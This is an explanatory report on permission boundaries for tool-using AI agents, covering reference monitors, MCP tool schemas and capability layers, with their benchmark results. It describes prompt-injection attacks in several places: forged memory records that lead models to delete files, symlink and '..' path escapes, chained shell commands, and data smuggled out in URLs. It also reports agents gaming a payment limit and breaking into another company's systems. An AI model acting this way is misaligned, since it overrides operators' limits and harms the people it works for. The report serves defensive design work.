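# Boundaries and permissions for tool-using AI agents: typed channels, limits on reach and mediated access

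## What is an action boundary for an AI agent, and why is one needed?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, acts on some of that text by running programs, sending messages or moving money. An action boundary is the part of the system that determines which requested actions take effect. It has a policy, which is the set of rules for allowing an action, refusing it or holding it for review. It also has a mediating layer, which receives each request and applies those rules. Most of the underlying ideas date from operating-system research in the 1970s and 1980s on how several people could share one computer without harming each other.

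### From a tool call to an external effect

On each pass through the loop, the harness gives the model a context, a single body of text containing the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model responds with plain text or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness reads the call, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and starts the next pass. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, divides such an exchange into three stages. In discovery, the agent retrieves descriptions of the available functions. In invocation, it supplies the arguments. In the last stage, the agent receives a result, which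 updates what it takes to be true and may set off further planning.

An external effect is a change outside the agent's own working state, such as a sent message, a payment or an edit to a file that other people use. A tool call has no external effect until the harness executes it, and some calls, such as a search of the agent's own notes, never have one. A program can therefore still block a call after the model has written it, before it takes effect.

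A recurring example in this report is an AI accounts assistant at a small firm. The assistant reads a mailbox where invoices arrive, writes to a shared folder, and pays known suppliers up to £500 per payment and £2,000 per day. To pay a stationer £180, the model writes a request, and the harness, which holds the bank credentials, can submit it to the bank. The model can't move money itself. If the harness submits every well-formed request, the £500 limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt. The limit becomes part of a boundary when the harness checks the amount against £500 and the day's total against £2,000 before submitting the request.

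### Why an agent may request something harmful

The most obvious cause is a mistake by the assistant, such as reading £48.00 as £4,800 or paying the same £300 invoice twice. The limit catches only the first error.

Another cause is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. Anyone who knows the address of the firm's mailbox can send an email that places text in the assistant's context, including a note that the finance director has already approved an urgent payment.

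An agent may also pursue a goal its operator did not intend. An assistant told to clear the invoice queue might split a £900 bill into two £450 payments, even though nobody has attacked it and it has misread nothing. Agents can go much further. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A developer who wants to reduce harmful requests must treat these causes differently. A boundary does not need to distinguish them, because a payment of £4,800 exceeds the limit whatever led to it. However, Shi and colleagues worry that an agent's permissions stay fixed even when its reliability changes. A hallucinating or hijacked agent keeps all its access, and the same permission to read email allows it to summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links.

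Shi and colleagues also give a proof that no program can check every agent in advance. If a verifier could label any agent safe or unsafe, it could be given an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary program and delete the root directory if and only if that program halts. The label would then reveal whether the program halts, which no algorithm can determine for all programs. They conclude that predefined permissions fail, which is more than the proof supports. The proof rules out a general method of predicting what agents will request, but a mediating layer can still refuse the deletion request when it arrives. The email example is a harder objection to answer, because the permission allows both the harmful use and the wanted one.

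### The classical vocabulary

Protection mechanisms began, as Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, put it, as a way to keep one user's malice or error from harming other users. His access matrix is still the usual starting point. It has a row for each subject (a person or program), a column for each resource, and in each cell the uses that the subject may make of the resource. For the firm in the example it might look like this:

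| | Mailbox | Shared folder | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts assistant | read | write | pay known suppliers, within the limits |
| Bookkeeper | read, send | read, write | pay anyone |
| Auditor | none | read | read statements |

A system can store the matrix by column, so that each resource carries a list of who may use it (an access control list), or by row, so that each subject carries a list of what it may use. The entries in a row are capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may have access to the object named in it. (The word has nothing to do here with how skilled a model is.)

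Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two arrangements are not interchangeable, although they look it. The matrix shows permissions at one moment but not the rules for changing them. Under access control lists, a program names a resource and the system then checks whether the program may use it, whereas a capability both designates the resource and authorises its use. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved in a formal model that access control and object capabilities differ fundamentally.

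The difference matters because of what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for people who are allowed through. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program. A harness running under the bookkeeper's login likewise carries out every tool call with the bookkeeper's full authority, including the authority to pay strangers.

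*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a permissions failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff gave the compiler permission to write files in the system directory because it stored usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing data.

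Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fall short. The compiler cannot refuse every file in the system directory, because some users have legitimate access to that directory. It cannot refuse the billing file by name, because there are other sensitive files and the staff will add more. Tymshare gave programs a way to switch between two authorities, but soon had programs that needed more than two. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler acting on authority from two sources with no way to keep them apart. With capabilities, the compiler holds one for the statistics file and the user supplies another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler.

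The accounts assistant is a deputy in this sense because the firm gives it the power to make payments, while whoever wrote the email supplies the text that prompts one.

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles recur throughout the work on agents. Least privilege means that a program should have only the privileges its job requires. An assistant that pays known suppliers, for example, should have a tool that does only that, rather than the bank login. This limits the damage from an error and shortens the list of programs to inspect when something goes wrong. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. Every relevant action an agent takes must therefore pass through the mediating layer, with no other route available. If the assistant could also run shell commands that could read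 a file containing the bank credentials, the check inside the payment tool would protect very little.

They also advise designers to refuse by default and list what is permitted. A mistake in that list tends to block something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed.

The component that does this checking is called a reference monitor, a term that dates from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor stands between subjects and resources and must meet three requirements: the system always invokes it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. Textbooks such as *Access Control Fundamentals* separate the monitor from the specification it enforces, just as a mediating layer is separate from a policy. For the accounts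 assistant, this means every payment goes through the check, the file holding the limits is kept outside the shared folder the assistant can write to, and a competent person can read and test all the checking code.

### Why an instruction to the model is not a boundary

The easiest way to limit the assistant is to write "never pay more than £500" in its system prompt. This fails Anderson's standard because nobody can verify a large language model the way they can verify a page of code. The limit is also open to tampering. Leong (2026) points out in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* that the system prompt, stored memory and tool results reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but an attacker who can write to the memory can put any claim of authority there, and the model cannot verify that claim from the text alone.

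Leong, an independent researcher, tested this with file deletion. In one experiment, the system prompt gave the agent read-only access and forbade use of the deletion tool, but the user asked for a deletion. Only a record in the agent's memory varied between conditions. When the record contained a claim that permissions had been temporarily raised, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini called the deletion tool in 50 of 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 of 50 and GPT-5.5 in none. None of the models called it when the record contained only a practical reason for the deletion, when it contained a prohibition on the deletion, or when there was no record.

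Instructions do help. In a larger test with a read-only prompt, 50 machine-written attacks on 15 models produced a delete call in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76 per cent), and 120 of those calls came from GPT-4.1-mini. But an attacker can choose the wording of the planted text. GPT-5.5 issued no delete calls when the text carried conspicuous markers of authority, but issued them in 84 per cent of 150 trials when the text calmly requested routine maintenance. Telling the model to inspect the record first is no more dependable. Under a system prompt that did not forbid deletion, GPT-4.1-mini deleted in 6 of 150 trials after one version of that instruction and in all 150 after a longer version that ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request.

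Even the count of forbidden calls depends on which calls the rule includes. In 14,294 trials on 29 models, the average rate was 1.21 per cent if only calls naming the protected directory counted, 12.9 per cent if calls on a parent directory counted too, and 20.2 per cent if any delete call did. Leong fixed the narrowest rule in advance and chose the parent-directory rule after seeing the data. The parent-directory rule seems closer to what an operator would care about, since deleting a parent directory normally deletes what is inside it.

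All these figures count the calls that the models wrote, but the harness determines whether a call runs. In a further test, with 316 to 450 trials in each cell, Leong placed a check in front of the deletion tool that required a valid token, a signed and expiring permission limited to a stated scope. With a forged record in the context, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden call in 99.4 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 in all of them, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. The check rejected every call that lacked a token, so the execution rate was zero for all four models. This rate measures the check rather than the models, since three of them attempted the call in nearly every trial.

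A sandbox test ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a real directory tree. In 750 of them, the software rejected a forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record before any model saw it. In the rest, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the folder their token covered, and none of the attempts succeeded. 34 of these attempts used a symbolic link, an entry inside the folder that points outside it. The software refused all 34 because it followed the link to its target, whereas a check that only compared the text of the path would have allowed them.

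In 42 trials, the planted text asked for a deletion inside the permitted folder, and the deletion went through in 31 of them. The token was genuine and the folder was the right one, but the request came from an attacker. This put the agent in the same position as Hardy's compiler. The accounts assistant is exposed in the same way, because an invented invoice for £450 in the name of a known supplier would satisfy every limit the firm has set.

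This is one author's work, with no independent replication and no released code or data. The current version withdraws several claims made in the first. Leong presents the sandbox as a test that fixed checks work as written, not as an estimate of how they would perform against an attacker who adapts. The checks also missed three of Gemini's calls, which named a code-execution tool that was not on the list of tools to be checked. The sandbox had no such tool, so nothing ran, but in a deployment with one, those calls would have bypassed the deletion check.

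## Through which channels can an agent act, and what does typing them add?

To apply different rules to payments and file edits, a mediating layer must be able to distinguish them. That requires a list of the kinds of external effects an agent can have. A channel is a kind of route through which an agent can cause such an effect. In a typed channel, requests and replies have a declared form that a program can check.

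### Eight channels

*AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) builds a formal model from a list of typed channels, a calculation of what an agent could do within a fixed number of steps, and a mediating layer that every external effect must pass through. "Physics" here means rules for how a system moves from one state to the next. The paper is a theoretical preprint without experiments. It presents its laws as conditions that a governable system would have to meet and does not claim that real deployments meet them.

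They model what they call an institution, a long-running deployment that keeps records, uses tools, may run several agents and can change what it will be able to do later. It has eight channels: network, shared files, execution, money, deployment, communication, spawning and connecting. The mediating layer, or membrane, is a function:

M(event, channel, state, policy, capabilities, budget) → ALLOW, REJECT or QUARANTINE

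The answer to a request therefore depends on its channel, the agent's permissions and the agent's remaining budget. The membrane must also record each decision before any effect occurs.

Spawning (starting another agent) and connecting (linking a new tool or system) may change nothing in the outside world. In Romanchuk and Bondar's example, an agent installs a payment connector and a credential for deploying software but uses neither. Many operators would treat this as routine configuration. Romanchuk and Bondar class it as an external effect that needs a decision, because the agent can now do things it could not do before. They count any change to the tools, the permissions or the links between agents as structural expansion, and by their formula even removing a permission counts. They accept such false alarms and leave operators to filter them.

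The authors name the channels without defining them, so the examples below rely on the ordinary meaning of each name.

| Channel | Example at the firm | May the accounts assistant do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Network | fetch messages from the mail server; open a link in an invoice | only the first |
| Shared files | save an invoice to the shared folder | yes |
| Execution | run a script that adds up a spreadsheet | no |
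| Money | pay the stationer £180 | yes, within the limits |
| Deployment | put a new version of the payment software into use | no |
| Communication | reply to a supplier | no |
| Spawning | start a second assistant to clear a backlog | no |
| Connecting | link the payroll system | no |

The channel the harness assigns to an effect determines what a rule can check. A payment order travels over the internet, so the harness could file it under network. A rule listing approved websites would then let through any payment sent to the bank's site. If the harness files the order under money, a rule can check the amount. Romanchuk and Bondar call their list of channels a partition, which implies that each effect belongs to exactly one channel. They tell developers to refine the list for each deployment, and their guarantees hold only if it is complete.

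The list also covers only outgoing channels. An incoming email is not an external effect of the assistant, even though it can carry a prompt injection.

### From a field to an effect label

The most common types in current agent systems are written in JSON Schema, a language for declaring what structured data must contain. Every Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool carries a schema for its input. In an example from the protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, a weather tool takes one required text field, the location. A payment tool built the same way might take a supplier as text and an amount as a number. The harness could reject a call that omits the supplier or gives the amount as "four hundred", but it would accept any number as the amount, including £4,800 or minus £50.

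A stricter schema can set a minimum and a maximum for the amount and replace the free text with a closed list of supplier codes. The harness can then reject a payment to anyone not on the list without judging what the model meant. MCP supports such schemas. According to the list of changes in its July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), tool schemas can use any keyword in the 2020 edition of JSON Schema. But a schema describes one call at a time, so it can express the firm's £500 limit but not its £2,000 daily limit, which depends on what the assistant has already spent.

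A declared effect label describes what the tool does. Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) list four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. The third hint is the useful one for the payment tool. If it is set to "no", a harness can avoid paying a £300 invoice twice by not retrying automatically after a lost connection. By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can write, destroy and reach outsiders, and that repeating a call is unsafe, although the maintainers report that clients vary in how strictly they follow this.

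The hints are much coarser than a list of channels, and none of them indicates whether a tool moves money or sends a message. The tool's provider also writes them, so a server can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat hints from untrusted servers as untrusted. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a hint that it cannot trust. The maintainers answer that a client can use hints to inform decisions, such as whether to ask the user for confirmation, but that guarantees have to come from network controls or a sandbox.

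Labels are more useful when a harness considers several tools together. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a scheme by Tim Kellogg in which a developer marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to text that an attacker may have written, and blue if it performs an action that an attacker must not trigger. The agent then avoids mixing red and blue tools. The accounts assistant cannot follow this rule as it stands, because its job is to read invoices from outsiders and pay them. Richer labels might help, but in spring 2026 the proposals before the responsible Model Context Protocol group were still drafts.

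None of these types can establish that a payment is correct. If the assistant enters supplier 17 for an invoice from supplier 71, and both codes are on the list, the call is well formed but pays the wrong supplier. Types also cannot establish that the caller has permission. MCP servers often issue a short text reference, such as a basket number, which the model copies into later calls. According to the specification, such a reference on a server with logins is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call that the caller may use it. Miller and colleagues drew this distinction between designating a resource and having permission to use it.

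### What MCP's declarations leave out

*Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces* (Pelov, 2026) distinguishes a declaration from a contract. A declaration is whatever a provider publishes about a tool's interface. A contract adds a stable identity for that interface, a defined way to check the tool's behaviour against it, and consequences if the two differ. Pelov argues that MCP has declarations but no contracts, and identifies four gaps.

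The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It has one author, proposes no mechanism and expires on 4 January 2027. Pelov does not appear to have revised it. Pelov chose MCP because it is the most widely deployed protocol of its kind, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits. But Pelov examined the November 2025 revision of MCP, and the project released a new one 25 days after the draft's date.

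**The protocol does not signal boundedness.** A tool can accept any object as input, declare nothing about its output, and still conform to the protocol, just as a tool with every field closed does. A client can read each schema, but it cannot tell whether a missing part is not applicable or was never specified. A policy program can recognise a schema that accepts only listed values, so Pelov overstates the problem in concluding that it must assume the loosest case for every tool. The specification also mentions the catch-all schema only for tools without parameters, and recommends a closed one instead. The wording was the same in the Model Context Protocol (2025) revision that Pelov examined, and the new revision adds no signal of boundedness.

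**Conformance is self-certified.** A server must return results that match its declared output schema, but the client only "should" check them, and no third party certifies compliance. The new revision keeps both rules and also requires servers to validate their inputs, so the party that wrote the declaration does that check too. For payments, the firm can largely avoid this problem by writing its own tool and checking each call in its own harness. If it connects to a payroll company's server, the harness can still check the form of each call, but the firm has to trust the company about what the server then does.

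**Declarations are not pinned.** A server may change its list of tools, including their schemas, and the declarations carry no version number or digest (a short fingerprint computed from the text). Suppose that on Monday the bookkeeper approves a payment tool whose schema caps the amount at £500, and on Thursday the server raises the cap to £5,000. The protocol does not tie the approval to the schema the bookkeeper read.

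The July revision narrows this gap slightly. The list must no longer differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request, and it now includes a period during which clients may treat it as fresh. But the list can still change over time, and the freshness period does not identify which version anyone approved. A harness can compute its own digest of the declaration when the bookkeeper approves the tool, and refuse calls if the declaration later changes. That would catch the new cap, but not a server that changes its behaviour while keeping the same schema.

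**Errors are untyped.** When a tool fails, the server returns a flag and some text meant to help the model correct itself. No field shows whether a retry is safe or whether part of the work has already happened. If the payment tool returns "connection lost", the flag doesn't show whether the £180 has left the account, so a model has to interpret the text. Pelov also points out that an attacker may be able to influence that text. The new revision reorganises the numeric codes for protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, but a failure inside a tool still comes back as text with a flag, and clients should pass it to the model.

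The next revision may address some of this. A roadmap from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, updated in November 2026, schedules the release for 30 March 2027 and includes plans for a redesigned tool result and version labels called ETags. The maintainers also want to examine standardised error handling. An ETag would help a client notice when an honest server changes a tool, but servers assign these labels themselves, so a dishonest server could change a tool and keep the old label.

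### Bounded and dynamic capabilities

Pelov wants to let providers declare that a tool is bounded. In the draft, a capability is an operation that an agent can invoke, such as a tool, rather than Saltzer and Schroeder's unforgeable ticket. A capability is bounded if schemas under a contract completely describe its inputs, outputs and errors, so that a program can decide without interpretation whether a call or a result conforms. A dynamic capability has a deliberately open interface, such as a question in ordinary English, so a model or a person has to interpret each call.

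A bounded tool can still be unpredictable. A bank may refuse a payment or take two days to process it, but the payment tool is bounded if its contract covers those outcomes. A tool that answers questions about old correspondence, by contrast, is dynamic. Pelov argues that many of the tools agents call are naturally bounded but lose that property when someone converts their fully typed interfaces into prose descriptions with loose schemas for the agent. The IETF's *Agent-Friendly HTTP API Profile* (2026), another individual draft, gives this some support, reporting that developers generate many MCP servers automatically from existing machine-readable descriptions.

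A bounded tool would allow two separate policy programs to reach the same answer about the same call, whereas the programs may legitimately disagree if a model has to interpret the call. An auditor could also check an old record mechanically against the contract in force at the time, instead of rereading prose and guessing. Pelov reports building a prototype with pinned contracts and checks on both sides of each call, but offers it only as evidence that the idea is feasible and publishes no measurements.

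The definition depends heavily on what "completely" means. A program can easily check a value against a schema that accepts any text, because all text conforms. Pelov lists database queries among the predictable operations, yet the MCP specification has an example tool, `execute_sql`, with one text field for the region and another for the query. Both fields are typed, but the query can read one row or delete a table. A tool that accepts only a supplier code and looks up that supplier's balance is usefully bounded, but `execute_sql` is not unless the contract also restricts the queries.

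Most agents also combine the two kinds of capability. The accounts assistant reads an invoice in free text, which needs interpretation, and then fills in a payment form that a program can check. Pelov asks which guarantees still hold when an agent moves from one to the other, but does not answer the question. The draft puts attacks hidden in legitimately returned content out of scope, and claims only that a bounded class would narrow the attack surface.

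### Separating computation from effect

Checks on tool calls do not cover effects that an agent can produce without a tool call. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) compares everything a system can do with everything its rules cover. Different teams usually maintain the capabilities and the rules, on different schedules, and the mismatch leaves three regions: governed capability, which the rules cover; ungoverned capability, which no rule covers; and what McCann calls theatre, which is rules for capabilities that do not exist.

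McCann describes an agent with an email tool, a database tool and a web browser, whose operator filters outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent retrieves sensitive data from the database, encodes it in a web address and opens that address in the browser, which the filter does not cover. The filter also checks email subjects for credit card numbers, although the agent has no access to any.

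The accounts assistant could also have all three regions. The harness checks its payments but may have no rule about what the assistant writes to the shared folder. The firm may also require two signatures for refunds, although the assistant has no refund tool. McCann worries mainly that such rules give a false sense of coverage, but some are worth keeping. For example, a rule that refuses every tool not on an approved list will cover new tools as soon as someone connects them.

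McCann's remedy is to make the two boundaries coincide by design. Ordinary code in the system can compute but cannot send, write or pay. It can only produce a directive, which is structured data describing an intended effect, its parameters and the requester. A separate layer checks every directive to see whether the requester has the necessary trust level and permission, then performs the effect or refuses. Because this layer examines the directive rather than the program that produced it, it avoids the limits that Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, places on predicting what arbitrary programs will do.

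McCann acknowledges that the separation is an old idea. For example, a program writes a file by sending a request to the operating system. The agent loop already separates the model from its actions, since the model only writes text and the harness carries out what it requests. Extending this to the harness and its tools is harder, because they are usually ordinary programs that can open files and network connections themselves. A faulty invoice reader could therefore contact an outside server without any tool call requesting it. In McCann's design, the invoice reader would have to request that connection too.

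McCann writes that most existing agent frameworks mix computation with effects, and that developers would have to rebuild them because no add-on can supply the guarantee. *Tool-Use Binding* (2026), an individual IETF draft later retitled *tool_use Is Not invoke()*, proposes a less demanding check that developers could add to an existing harness. Under the draft, a model's tool request has no effect until a local program has taken a digest of the arguments and verified the authority for that action. This would not meet McCann's test, because it covers only the effects that begin as tool requests.

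The checks may add little running time. In 50 runs on a system built to McCann's design, the median time was 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them, which McCann calls indistinguishable. But the mean was 0.32 milliseconds with the checks and 0.26 without them, and 50 runs on one type of computer are too few to establish how much time the checks add. McCann, the paper's only author, works at a company called Mashin.

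Even complete separation ensures only that a check takes place. In the browser example, the directive to open the web address, with the stolen data encoded in the address, would now reach the mediating layer, which would still need a rule that recognises the data or restricts the destination. McCann concedes that a system built this way will faithfully enforce a bad policy.

### When one channel is a general shell

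A shell is a program that accepts typed commands and runs other programs. Coding agents often have one because it lets them use any software on the machine without a separate tool for each program. The eight-channel scheme classes it under execution. But if the shell's account has the necessary access, a single command can also send a file over the network, email a customer, instruct the bank, start another agent or install a connector. The agent can then use the other seven channels without going through their own tools, so the rules on those tools no longer limit it.

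Giving a shell command a type adds almost nothing, because the type is just text. Labelling the shell tool adds little more, since an accurate label would mark it as able to write, destroy and reach anyone. The MCP maintainers warn that an agent with unrestrained shell access is "one injected instruction away from exfiltration", whether the shell came through MCP or was built into the application. They cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a tool that read the calendar and a tool that ran code on the user's machine.

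A shell also exposes a weakness in McCann's criterion. Suppose the system treats "run this command" as a directive, and the mediating layer checks only that the agent has permission to run commands. Every command then passes through the layer, so the two boundaries appear to coincide, even though the layer doesn't check what the command will do. The separation remains meaningful only if any program the command starts also lacks direct access to the outside world. Romanchuk and Bondar's model has a similar difficulty, because a command that downloads a new program gives the agent a new tool. Unless the membrane can detect what the command does, it will record the execution but not the connection.

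An operator could replace the shell with a fixed set of commands that take typed arguments, such as one that converts an invoice to text and accepts only a file from a named folder. This restores a bounded interface, but the agent loses the flexibility that made the shell useful. Some of the permitted programs may be able to start other programs, so the operator has to examine each one.

The alternative is to allow any command and restrict the environment where commands run. A shell under the bookkeeper's login would have all of the bookkeeper's ambient authority. If the shell runs instead in a sandbox that holds only copies of the invoices, with no network connection and no bank credentials, the assistant can write any script to add up the figures. To pay someone, it still has to call the payment tool, and the harness checks the supplier and the amount.

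## How is a single proposed action allowed or refused?

When the accounts assistant asks to pay a supplier, the harness has to turn one structured request into a decision. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, give a compact definition of what the harness should test. Their system, CapScope, is a permission layer for coding agents that keeps each agent's permissions outside the model's context. A capability in CapScope is a pair, Cap[e, φ], where e is an effect type and φ is a predicate, a test that takes the arguments of a call and returns true or false. The capability covers a call to tool t with arguments a when

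eff(t) = e and φ(a) = true

If the agent holds no capability that covers the call, the harness blocks it and tells the model so.

CapScope has only three effect types, Read, Write and Exec (running a command), but the definition also works for money. The firm's rule could be Cap[Money, φ], where φ is true if the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is above zero and no more than £500.

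### The check, step by step

Suppose the assistant requests a payment of £480 to the stationer and then another of £520.

1. The harness looks up the tool's name in its own register and rejects any name it doesn't recognise.
2. It normalises the arguments. The model might write "£480", "480.00" or "480 GBP", so the harness converts the amount to pence and the supplier's name to a code. It rejects whatever it cannot convert.
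3. It looks up the tool's effect type, Money, in a table that the model cannot edit.
4. It applies the predicate, which returns true for £480 and false for £520.
5. It submits the £480 payment. It either refuses the £520 payment or asks the bookkeeper.

In CapScope, an approval by the user creates a new capability, and the model can't approve its own request.

A real policy has many rules, and they can conflict. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that resolves conflicts by checking rules in a set order. It first refuses anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions, then anything that changes data if the session is read-only, then anything forbidden for this run. It then checks the operator's general rules and the defaults of the current permission mode, and applies the first rule that matches. If the bookkeeper forbids payments to the stationer for today's run because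 of a dispute, a standing rule that allows payments to known suppliers cannot override that ban.

Agentao has four permission modes, each a set of defaults for a whole session. "Read-only" permits inspection, and "plan" permits planning and safe inspection. "Workspace-write" permits controlled file edits but asks before broad shell or network actions. "Full-access" permits ordinary actions while keeping the checks for high-risk ones. Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. In the last and loosest step of their procedure, when no rule matches, the harness asks for confirmation if the tool is marked as needing it and otherwise allows the call. A payment tool that somebody forgot to mark could therefore run without confirmation. Saltzer and Schroeder would instead refuse any call that no rule matches.

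### Why the harness normalises paths first

Suppose the assistant may write only to the folder `shared/invoices`. The path `shared/invoices/../payroll/salaries.csv` begins with the permitted text, but `..` means "go up one folder", so the path leads to a payroll file. A symbolic link inside the invoices folder could lead there too, as in Leong's sandbox test. CapScope resolves both before it applies the predicate, which checks whether the resulting path is the permitted folder or lies below it. Comparing only the opening characters would also let through `shared/invoices-old`, a different folder.

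Commands need similar treatment. A coding agent may have permission to run `pytest`, which runs a Python project's tests. A rule that accepted any text beginning with "pytest" would also accept `pytest; curl` followed by a web address, which runs the tests and then contacts a website. CapScope splits a compound command and checks every part. But it ignores redirections, which send a command's output to a file, and it lets search commands such as `grep` read outside the permitted folders. `pytest` itself also runs whatever code the project contains. Bouras and colleagues leave all three problems to a sandbox.

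### Who writes the rules?

The firm can write its payment rule in one line because it knows its suppliers and its limit. An assistant that handles many kinds of task needs different permissions for each.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language for such rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, and the harness blocks any call that matches no rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a version of Progent that relied mainly on handwritten policies, with optional help from a model. It objects that people write incomplete or mistaken policies, and that hostile text in a tool result might lead the mechanism that updates the policies to loosen them.

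In Progent's latest version, a model writes the first policy from the user's task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that decides logical questions mechanically, then compares the old and new policies. If the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows, the update counts as narrowing and takes effect at once. An expansion needs approval. An update that removes one permission and adds another has to count as an expansion, because otherwise the agent could gain a permission without approval.

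In an example from Shi, He and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One task is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack, which requires approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name, which doesn't require approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows this instruction and proposes adding the tool for sending email, the solver flags an expansion and the approver can refuse it. But the legitimate and malicious requests both came from text the agent had read, so the approver has to tell them apart. An operator can configure Progent to approve every expansion automatically,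 which would remove this protection.

In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a model compiles new rules for each task. It sees the user's request and an operator-controlled list of tool schemas, but no emails, web pages or tool results. The rules specify where each sensitive argument must come from. If the bookkeeper writes "pay the stationer £180", the supplier and the amount must both match her request, and the permission covers one payment. If an injected email led the agent to send the £180 to another account, the check would reject the call even though the tool and amount were correct. If she writes "pay the amount on invoice 41", the rule can require the amount to match a named field in the output of the tool that read the invoice. ToolFence therefore tracks where a value came from, though less completely than systems that follow data through a whole program.

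If the task turns out to need a step that the first set of rules omits, ToolFence passes the proposed call to another model, which can add a permission. This second model receives the call's exact arguments, which an attacker may have chosen. Only the model that compiles the rules is fully isolated from untrusted text.

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) limit which tools the agent can see. An agent asked to summarise an email does not need tools that send, forward or delete mail, so the harness leaves them out of the agent's tool list. A risky tool appears only when it is the next step on the lowest-cost route to the goal and a trusted step has recorded the necessary authorisation, such as a confirmed payment. The harness must also reject calls to hidden tools, because models sometimes name tools they do not have, as Gemini did in Leong's tests.

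A system that hides tools still needs the predicate to check the arguments of each call. Once the payment tool is visible, Iyer and Babu's method treats payments of £480 and £520 alike, and they list bad arguments to an authorised tool among the things it does not prevent.

### How well the rules work

The table compares each system's results with those of an undefended agent. AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB) test agents that encounter planted instructions while doing ordinary tasks, and ASB also covers poisoned memory. MCPTox puts the attack in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB spreads it over many steps.

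| System and benchmark | Attack success, without and with the system | Tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | reported as maintained |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | reported as maintained |
| ToolFence, AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ToolFence, ASB | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| ToolFence, MCPTox | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
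| ToolFence, AgentLAB | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |
| CapScope, five software repairs | 63% → 4% | 96% → 91% |
| Capability minimisation, RiskGate | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

These figures all come from the systems' developers and can't be used to rank the systems. The undefended agents on AgentDojo already differ by almost a factor of two. The ToolFence figures are for one model, Qwen3-max, and ToolFence's completion rates are for tasks without an attack, whereas every CapScope run included an attack.

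The RiskGate result follows almost by definition from the benchmark's design. Iyer and Babu built the benchmark themselves, with simulated tools and a scripted agent that obeys any injected instruction whose tool it can see. In a further test with seven real models, attacks succeeded in 25 per cent of trials under an earlier filter that ignored risk, and in none under their filter. The 25 per cent rate was the same for every model because the earlier filter exposed the dangerous tool too soon in 20 of the 80 tasks. The benchmark also treats reading an email as establishing approval to delete it, which few operators would accept.

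In ToolFence's test on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, a list of permitted tools was much too coarse, and rules fixed at the start were too strict. When Li and colleagues removed the checks on sensitive arguments, attack success rose from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent. Removing the judge that adds missing permissions hardly changed attack success, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3 to 35.8 per cent. AgentLAB was the hardest benchmark because its attacks make a malicious step look like a necessary part of the work, and the judge may then approve it.

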